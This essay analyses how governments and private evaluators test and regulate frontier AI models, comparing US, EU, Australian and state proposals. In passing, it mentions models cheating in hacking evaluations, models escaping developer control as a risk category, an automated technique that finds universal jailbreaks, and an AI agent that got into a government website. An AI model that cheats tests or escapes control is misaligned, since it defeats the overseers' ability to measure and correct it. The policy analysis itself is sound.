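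The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency, the NSA, over a civilian one such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent. The NSA has expertise in hacking and can compare a model's abilities with attacks that other testers may not know about. It may also want to use the models, which might make it less willing to antagonize the companies that make them. Three days after signing the order, President Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

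The NSA also writes the test it applies. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside business. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as federal agencies decide whether to authorise a cloud service after an outside assessor has examined it.

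This would give the NSA a technically competent second opinion from people who take no money from developers. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of these laboratories. A laboratory could safely report a faulty test question, but it would have less reason to tell its sponsor that the whole benchmark measured the wrong thing. The extra step would also use up some of the 30 days, which the federation considers manageable because the laboratories already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

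### Testing by duty

In early June 2026, the same week as the executive order, OpenAI published "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", its own plan for a federal law. The law would strengthen CAISI and require developers to submit frontier models to it before release. CAISI could not block a release, however, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The law would also require annual outside audits and override state laws on the same risks.

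Even without a veto, a compulsory test would prevent developers from avoiding the government's testers or choosing friendlier ones, and it would give officials time to warn hospitals or power companies about a model they could not stop. The plan also leaves developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. A company that released a model against CAISI's written advice would be in a weak position if victims later sued it. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI addresses liability only in a single statement of principle. Lawmakers would have to turn that statement into a rule that courts could apply.

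Khan's main objection is that Congress could override state laws the day it passed the bill, while CAISI would need years to work out how to test for some of the risks. No accepted method exists for measuring loss of control over a model, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. CAISI would develop those methods with the companies it would test. If the state laws lapsed first, developers would temporarily face neither those laws nor a working federal test. Khan also doubts that the plan needs a new private auditing industry. Because there are only about five frontier developers, she thinks the government might do the assessments faster and more independently itself.

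Australia announced a different kind of duty on 10 November 2026. Its government plans to legislate for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
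- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", while the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. Separating the two jobs could help the institute keep developers' trust. The plan followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate. The same day, ministers accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident.

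The announcement did not specify which companies count as frontier developers, what the independent evaluation must involve, or when the law would start. It also did not mention a power to hold back a model that failed. Australia may have less leverage than the United States, because it could keep a foreign model out of its own market but the developer could still release it elsewhere.

### Delay

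A government can sometimes delay a release just by asking. In late June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American developer before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI began a limited preview, which it said was at the government's request. Fortune (2026) contrasts this arrangement, which OpenAI described as voluntary, with the position of Anthropic, which had just had to take its models offline. Anthropic's experience gave OpenAI reason to think that refusing could have consequences.

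OpenAI later set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, cites an Axios report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with executives. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* adds that US authorities had not publicly confirmed the approval. An informal delay like this is quick and flexible, but it produces no published findings that others could challenge or the next developer could learn from. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Altman accepted the idea of extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

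The American AI Security Act would create a legal basis for delaying releases. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. A developer would have to give the NSA its model before first release and again after any substantial modification, along with information about how it trained and tested the model and planned to deploy it. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which is a wider remit than it has under the executive order.

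Each review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

US merger law also requires large companies to notify the government before merging and usually wait 30 days, after which they can complete the deal unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court. The deadline protects companies from an agency that never answers. A similar deadline for AI would also reward developers for answering questions slowly, unless it was paused while the NSA waited for answers. If the NSA could recommend that a developer not release a model at all, the review would be close to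 a licensing requirement.

A full review with its extension would take 60 days. OpenAI's last two flagship models came out 75 days apart, so an NSA review could take up most of the time between releases. The rule on modifications could lengthen the review. Developers change a model repeatedly in the weeks before launch, and if every substantial change started a new review, they would have good reason to leave flaws they found late unfixed. If no change started a new review, the NSA might approve a model that differed from the one the public received.

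Gottheimer argues for compulsory review because voluntary schemes depend on good behaviour. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Gottheimer, 2026), he praised how Anthropic had worked with officials after announcing its Mythos model, but said the country could not trust every developer to do the same. The GPT-5.6 episode suggests that large American companies will usually cooperate when the White House asks. Compulsory review would matter more for a company less exposed to government pressure, or under a president who chose not to ask.

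### A court order

Anthropic has proposed a narrower power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft bill, which Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department. Only the department could then act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending it.

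Under the bill, the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents the leading developers have disclosed did that much harm. This gives a fair idea of how high the threshold is, although the government could act before any such harm occurred.

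The evidence may still be hard to produce. A test can show that a model gives correct answers about pathogens or breaks into a simulated network, but to satisfy the judge, officials would have to connect that result to a real attack of a certain size in the near future. A model that gave modest help to thousands of petty criminals might cause $1 billion in losses without anyone being able to foresee a particular billion-dollar event.

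A court offers a developer protection against a hostile administration, because officials must produce evidence and the developer can answer it. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days, so court review need not be too slow. Secret evidence would be a harder problem than speed, because the developer's lawyers might need security clearance before they could contest a case based on a classified benchmark.

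### Orders without a judge

The EU's AI Act gave the European Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and the Commission can use them without going to court first. It can demand documents from a developer. It can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough to show whether the developer has complied or when it wants to investigate a risk that could affect the EU as a whole. For an evaluation, it can ask for access through the ordinary software interface or for the source code.

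If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

These powers are already in force, and they are the broadest over frontier models that any of the laws or plans discussed here would give a civilian authority. A developer of a model that may pose such risks must notify the Commission and evaluate the model, but can then put it on sale without passing a government test or waiting for approval. A recall also cannot remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary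 suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

On 12 June 2026, without waiting for such a law, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic blocked all users to be sure of complying. Two weeks later the department let about 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

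The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the most likely authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department notify a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

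Export rules are hard to apply to chatbots. They can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a person who types questions into Fable receives only its answers, not the model itself. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that individual answers could count as releases, but that the order named the models without identifying any controlled information they would reveal. The department's export bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release. No court ruled on these points before the department lifted the controls.

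The factual basis for the order was just as unclear. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the department that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic examined a demonstration of the alleged technique and said it exposed only minor weaknesses, comparable to those in other widely available systems. Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress the order was based on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), wrote that the order was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds".

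When the temporary controls on the two models were lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in them, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models. The department thus used the order to gain influence over later releases.

Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that the president cannot go beyond voluntary review without Congress. He may be right about tests, because no existing statute clearly requires a developer to submit a model. But the June order showed that the executive could still halt a model.

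### A licence

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a model until the government had approved it. A Senate bill from 2024, now defunct, came close to this. It would have created a federal office to review models for national security risks and banned the deployment of risky ones, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

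Amodei revived the idea in a June 2026 essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential", published with a longer framework from Anthropic. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it and can ground the aircraft later if a fault appears. Khan describes Anthropic's version as a testing regime in which the government could block a deployment that failed testing or reverse one that had already happened. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that the agency would have that power from its first day, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews.

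Anthropic's November bill appears to give the government much weaker power over releases than the June framework, although Baker Botts presents the bill as that framework in legal form. Under the aviation plan, the agency that tested a model could keep it off the market simply because it failed. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to decide to bring a case after a bad result, then persuade a judge that one of three kinds of disaster was foreseeable. The developer could presumably sell the model in the meantime. The government could still block a release with a court order, so Anthropic has not entirely abandoned its earlier position, but it has moved most of the burden of proof from the developer to the state.

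Anthropic may have wanted votes from Republicans who oppose licensing but could find a judge easier to accept. Its experience that summer may also have played a part. The government, already in a bitter dispute with the company, issued the order against Mythos and Fable two days after Amodei's essay. The draft would seem to rule out a repeat, because the Commerce Department would have to go to court first. That requirement would help any developer with enemies in Washington, but it would equally protect a developer whose model was dangerous.

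Aviation is also a much slower industry. US rules give a manufacturer five years to complete an application for a new airliner, and it can ask for an extension. An AI agency would have to decide in weeks, using tests that experts do not yet agree on. Approving too few models would hold back useful ones and push customers towards foreign ones, while approving nearly everything to keep up might make the public more confident than the tests justified.

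### The case for government

Only a state can compel a company to submit a model and punish it for refusing. A government can also use secret information that it would not share with a private tester. OpenAI says in its plan that no private company can match the government's weapons expertise or its access to classified intelligence. Gottheimer likewise argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

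Khan accepts that these advantages are real but doubts that testers can easily use them. Intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and CAISI would need arrangements for sharing data and enough people with clearance to read it, and she says these do not exist in usable form. The Congressional Research Service also warns that federal systems holding details of many companies' models would attract spies and criminals.

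Political control is a more immediate problem. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited months earlier to help run the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had lost one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

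Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Officials are not known to have altered any results, but outsiders could not tell if the centre does not publish them. The risk would grow with the centre's power. Under a licensing law, an official who can suppress a CAISSI report today could also favour one company's model or delay a rival's. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives this worry some basis, even if the June order had a sound technical reason.

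Governments also hire slowly, and hiring people who need security clearance takes even longer. The executive order told the federal personnel office to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists, but relied on existing budgets. If a law imposed the NSA's 30-day review deadline before the agency had enough testers, many of its reviews would become a formality, because models could be released once the deadline passed.

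American testing has also depended heavily on who is president. Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and a successor could revoke Executive Order 14409 as easily. An act of Congress would last longer, though the president could still choose who ran the agency. The problem is partly political as well as legal. UK AISI has no statutory basis either, yet Labour kept it after defeating the Conservatives, who had founded it, and changed "Safety" in its name to "Security".

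A court, a published standard or an appeal could limit favouritism, but would make decisions somewhat slower or less secret. Of the American proposals, Anthropic's bill gives developers the most protection from political pressure and the government the least room to act on an uncertain danger. The American AI Security Act would let the NSA act on weaker evidence, but would leave much to the judgment of that one secretive agency.

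| Arrangement | Who can block a model | On what finding | If the tester misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements (in use) | Nobody | None | The developer can release |
| Executive Order 14409 (in use) | Nobody | None; the NSA only decides whether a model is "covered" | The developer can release; 30 days is the maximum |
| OpenAI's plan (proposal) | Nobody before release | None | The developer can release |
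| Australia's plan (announced) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The NSA, through recommendations that the developer must generally carry out | Serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats | The developer can release |
| Anthropic's draft bill (private draft) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from three listed causes | Release does not wait for a test; a judge must halt the model |
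| EU AI Act (in force) | The European Commission, by restriction, withdrawal or recall | Breach of the act or a serious risk across the EU | Release does not wait for a test |
| US export controls (used in June 2026) | The Commerce Department | National security risk, with no published test or threshold | No deadline; the order lasts until the department lifts it |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency (proposal) | The agency | Failure of its tests | Not specified |

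## Private evaluators approved by the state

A government without enough testers can approve private evaluators and require developers to hire one. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a low enough risk of catastrophe, and the evaluators work out how to check for it. Approved firms compete for developers' business and can lose their approval if they do poor work. California and Illinois have each enacted part of this arrangement, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would enact nearly all of it.

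### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, proposed government-licensed private regulators for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed the proposal in a 2023 paper. They thought governments lacked the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies regulating themselves would not be accountable to the public. Under their plan, the government sets the outcomes and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Every company covered by the law must buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The government oversees the regulators and can withdraw their licences.

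Competition is supposed to improve testing methods. A private regulator that found a cheaper way to detect a danger would win clients at once, whereas a government agency might need years to change its rules.

State approval of private evaluators works best when the government can observe outcomes. Clark and Hadfield's 2019 example was commercial drones, whose software an attacker might fool. An agency could count drone accidents and compare the records of two evaluators. Catastrophes caused by AI models are too rare for that. A strict evaluator and a lax one could both go years without a disaster, so the government would have to judge their methods. To do so, it would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

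### California

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that set up official recognition for evaluators but don't require any developer to use them. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe their qualifications, benchmarks and methods. The agency must have procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

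A designated organisation can take a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. It must be free of that company's control. Each year it reports to the agency and the legislature on its own methods and funding, but not on its findings about individual developers.

The legal benefit to developers is small. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court would probably have considered such an audit anyway. An early version of the bill offered certified developers a defence against personal-injury claims, a much stronger reason to volunteer.

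From 2029, the second law requires auditors to register with the agency before they offer or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration does not test competence, and the state must publish a statement that it does not endorse the auditors. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra would probably not need registration, because it measured what a model could do, not whether OpenAI was complying with the law.

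AB 1405 has the more detailed independence rules. An auditor cannot audit its own work or have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. It cannot assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a client for a year after the audit, but the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

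The auditor gives the client a report that notes any gaps in the auditor's access, and neither of them has to publish it. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version of the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals CAISI's annual budget.

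### Illinois

Illinois requires independent audits of frontier AI developers but does not approve the auditors. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, which made Illinois the first state with such a requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already had frontier AI laws, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies the compulsory audit as the main difference between those laws and the new one.

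The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, but no official has to confirm this.

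Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The rule on financial interests may be too narrow. It would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but a consulting firm that promoted the developer's products, as Accenture does for Anthropic, might argue that it had no financial interest in the company itself. California's wording, which covers business relationships, would be more likely to exclude such a firm.

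Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Officials have no clear right to the full version. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which is little for a company of this size. A good audit doesn't protect the developer from lawsuits.

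The larger gap is that developers write most of the standards the auditor checks them against. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds and uses outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum for either, so a company could receive a clean report by keeping weak commitments.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill tries to close that gap by having the evaluator judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the same day, with no later action listed as of 9 September. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

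The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two layers of review. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment.

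A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license these verifiers. An applicant would submit its benchmarks and methods and show that it was independent of the whole AI industry, a stricter test than having no stake in one client. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence, fell behind the technology, or departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.

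Verifiers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and likelihood of each. Like Anthropic's draft, the bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether faster drug research justifies a slightly higher chance of a pandemic. That decision is political as well as technical, and the bill would leave much of it to a private firm chosen by the developer.

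The reporting rules are much stronger than those in Illinois. A verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether those fixes were enough. The public would get a redacted copy of the report, while the under secretary and the attorney general could demand the full version. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model.

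The bill would give developers no immunity, but it would exempt them from state audit rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names the Illinois law among those the bill is meant to override. Overriding these laws would leave a gap, because very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the under secretary licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. If no applicant qualified, the verifier requirement would never take effect, although the yearly audit would still apply.

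### The EU code

The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, covers models that may pose what the EU calls systemic risks, such as helping with biological weapons or escaping human control. Before putting such a model on the market, a company that has signed the code must test the model itself and have qualified independent evaluators test it too.

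The code excuses developers from using outside evaluators in two cases. A developer doesn't need them for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable earlier model. This exception is sensible for a smaller version of a product already on sale, and should rarely apply to a company's most capable model. A developer can also go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

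Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators need expertise in the risk they assess, experience of testing models and adequate security, but the developer decides who meets these conditions. The developer sends any reports from the evaluators to the European Commission's AI Office with its own report on the model, or explains why it used no outside evaluators. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign when the code came out.

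### A yearly audit or a test of each model

An audit of a company can find problems that a model test would miss, such as weak security or managers who ignore their own rules. But the audit may come long after a release. At OpenAI's recent pace, one yearly audit would cover almost five flagship models. Only the EU code generally calls for an independent test before each major release.

| Measure | Who must be evaluated | Review of the company | Independent test before each release | Legal benefit to the developer |
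|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Optional | No | Courts may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Sets rules for auditors only | No | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Yearly from 2028 | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large and very large developers | Yearly audit; for the very large, also an assessment at least every six months | No | Overrides state audit laws |
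| EU code | Signatories with models that may pose systemic risks | Mainly covers models | Yes, with two exceptions | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
| ARI's blueprint (proposal) | Developers above thresholds for computing and spending | Continuous | Tests at "critical times", not clearly before every release | Counts as compliance with state rules that are equivalent or weaker |

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act require developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must include their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part, so a company that used no outside evaluator would have to disclose that. The under secretary could order an extra assessment after a substantial change to a model. Without such an order, a developer could release a more dangerous model soon after a favourable assessment. The verifier would have seven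 days from realising that its earlier conclusion no longer held to report this, and the model might already be on sale by then.

### Choosing the most lenient evaluator

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can usually replace it. An evaluator that often finds serious problems may therefore lose business to one that rarely does. An evaluator can be lenient without falsifying anything by running fewer tests, accepting the developer's explanations or defining its task narrowly.

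Private evaluators in other industries have been more lenient when they faced more competition. In New York, state-licensed private garages test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found a similar effect in credit ratings, which companies buy from the agencies that rate them. As a third agency gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

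AI evaluators would be more visible than garages, and missing a serious danger could ruin their reputation. But an AI evaluator that failed a developer's model might lose half its income, while a garage that fails a car loses one customer among thousands. Under the FRONTIER Act, each evaluator applying for approval would propose its own benchmarks, so a developer could also compare the approved plans in advance and look for the one it was most likely to satisfy. The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, regards this variety as an advantage because verifiers could keep improving their methods. The variety would be an advantage if the government set the minimum standard high enough that no approved plan was easy to satisfy.

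### Keeping evaluators strict

The most direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would move towards this gradually. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, holds that no healthy market of verifiers exists, so government examiners would do all the work at first. Once officials certified that there were enough capable verifiers for a particular risk, the developer would hire one for that risk while the government continued its own examination. In the last phase, the government would assign a second verifier to work alongside the one the developer chose.

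Private verifiers would check only whether a developer had followed its published framework. The government would always decide whether the framework was adequate, which avoids the FRONTIER Act's problem of leaving a political decision to a company. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator. Verifiers would rotate, and none could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

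An assigned verifier has little reason to please the developer, but it may try to please the officials who assign the work. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system, in which a government-appointed board would assign credit-rating agencies to certain complex securities. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the question first, and the commission never set up an assignment system.

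Two verifiers examining the same company can also act as a check on each other. Under ARI's plan, a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but would not make this routine. Repeat assessments can expose an unusually lenient evaluator, but they are less useful when all evaluators rely on the same weak test. Someone in government must also be able to determine which of two conflicting reports is right.

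The FRONTIER Act would mostly prevent victims from suing careless evaluators. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Fathom wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but under the bill a merely negligent one could lose its licence and would owe the victims nothing. The sponsors' practical reason is that a small evaluator could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer willing to cover one.

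As a compromise, ARI proposes allowing some protection from liability while the government is also examining the developer, and reducing it once regulators depend mainly on private verifiers. A cap on damages with compulsory insurance might work better than either full immunity or unlimited liability, because the evaluator would still have something to lose and insurers would have a reason to check its work.

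The threat to revoke a verifier's approval is credible only if others can take over its work. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms remained to audit most big American companies, and regulators have worried since about losing another. An AI regulator with two or three verifiers would have the same problem. The FRONTIER Act would require revocation if a verified model turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. That would encourage verifiers to put their doubts in writing, although they might list so many minor ones that readers would miss the serious ones.

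### Five customers

Khan estimates that there are only about five frontier developers, a serious problem for any plan that relies on competition. If three verifiers divided five clients among themselves, each would get at least half of its income from this work from one client. Even a verifier that served all five at equal fees would get 20% of that income from each. A strict revenue cap would therefore be impossible to meet without other business, and adjusting the cap to the size of the market, as ARI suggests, would permit much of the dependence the cap is supposed to prevent.

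Dividing the work by type of risk would create more contracts. ARI lists five areas, including hacking, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. If each of five developers were examined twice in each area, there would be 50 assignments, some of which the government would keep. But each area would have only ten, and perhaps very few qualified firms, because a firm that understands pathogens may know little about hacking.

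Evaluators could also earn money from work outside frontier AI. California's laws cover AI of every kind, so a registered auditor might spend most of its time on hiring or lending software. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialised work, so a large accounting firm could hold the licence and hire SecureBio for the biology. Such a firm would depend less on frontier developers. However, if every licensed firm hired the same few specialists, developers would get the same tests whichever firm they chose. Large consulting firms may also sell AI products, which would make it hard for them to show independence from the industry.

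Private evaluators can still add staff and expertise that the government lacks, even if there are too few of them for competition to keep standards high. Anthropic's draft bill also relies on registered evaluators, but leaves any attempt to halt a model to the Commerce Department and a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers existed and how independent they were. If it found that they were too few or not independent enough, there would be no government examiners ready to replace them under the bill. ARI's plan would provide government examiners, but only if Congress first paid for a large public testing staff, which the United States does not yet have.

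## How standards are written, revised and recognised abroad

A government agency or private firm that examines a model needs a standard to examine it against. Writing one requires technical decisions, such as how long to let a model attempt a task, and political ones, such as how much danger to accept. The tests in a standard can go out of date within months, but countries usually take years to agree on an international one.

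### One standard from start to finish

A standards body that wants to reduce the danger from models that can hack would first choose which harm to address. A criminal might use a model to break into a company's network, or a model might attack someone without instructions. The first danger depends on what the model can do and the second on what it tends to do, so they need different tests. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU similarly advise outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to measure its components separately.

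The body then needs a threshold. It might classify a model as dangerous if it breaks into a simulated company network without human help in at least half of its attempts. Science alone can't determine the right figure. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models but also hold back more harmless ones, and someone has to decide which mistake is worse.

The standard needs to describe the test in detail, including the version of the model, its tools, the number of attempts and the computing power it can use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that raising the usual limits on computing power changed how capable models appeared and how fast the best ones seemed to be improving. Two honest testers who set different limits could therefore put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold. The standard must also tell testers how to handle cheating by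 models, which AISI found in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that results vary more as testers move from single models to groups of agents working together.

Next, the body must decide what protection is adequate once a model crosses the threshold. It could require safeguards that withstand a set number of hours of expert attack, or restrict the model to vetted customers. A fixed list of defences would soon be out of date. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards on many different requests. It worked even on the best-defended systems, so a developer that met a standard in January might have failed it by March.

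A more flexible approach is to require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI regards full safety cases as a long-term goal and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. A safety case can address a new attack immediately, but its quality depends on the reviewer, because the standard no longer specifies what is good enough.

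A standards body needs rules for revising and retiring its standards. A new attack technique or a run of near-perfect scores could trigger an unscheduled revision. When the body retires a test, it must decide whether models that passed it can stay on sale. Older cars usually remain legal when crash standards tighten, but a widely used AI model might need another test because a weakness that nobody knew how to exploit at its release may now be easy to exploit.

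### Which models a standard covers

Governments and developers have used or proposed four ways to decide which models a standard covers: the amount of computing used in training, the developer's revenue or spending, benchmark scores, and a classified test of ability. A hypothetical model, Kestrel, shows how much the choice matters.

Kestrel's developer is a young company that has $200 million in annual revenue and has spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years. Training the model took 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Kestrel matches the best models on public tests of biology and programming, but it is poor at hacking because the company removed most of the security material from its training data.

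| Method | Example | Is Kestrel covered? |
|---|---|---|
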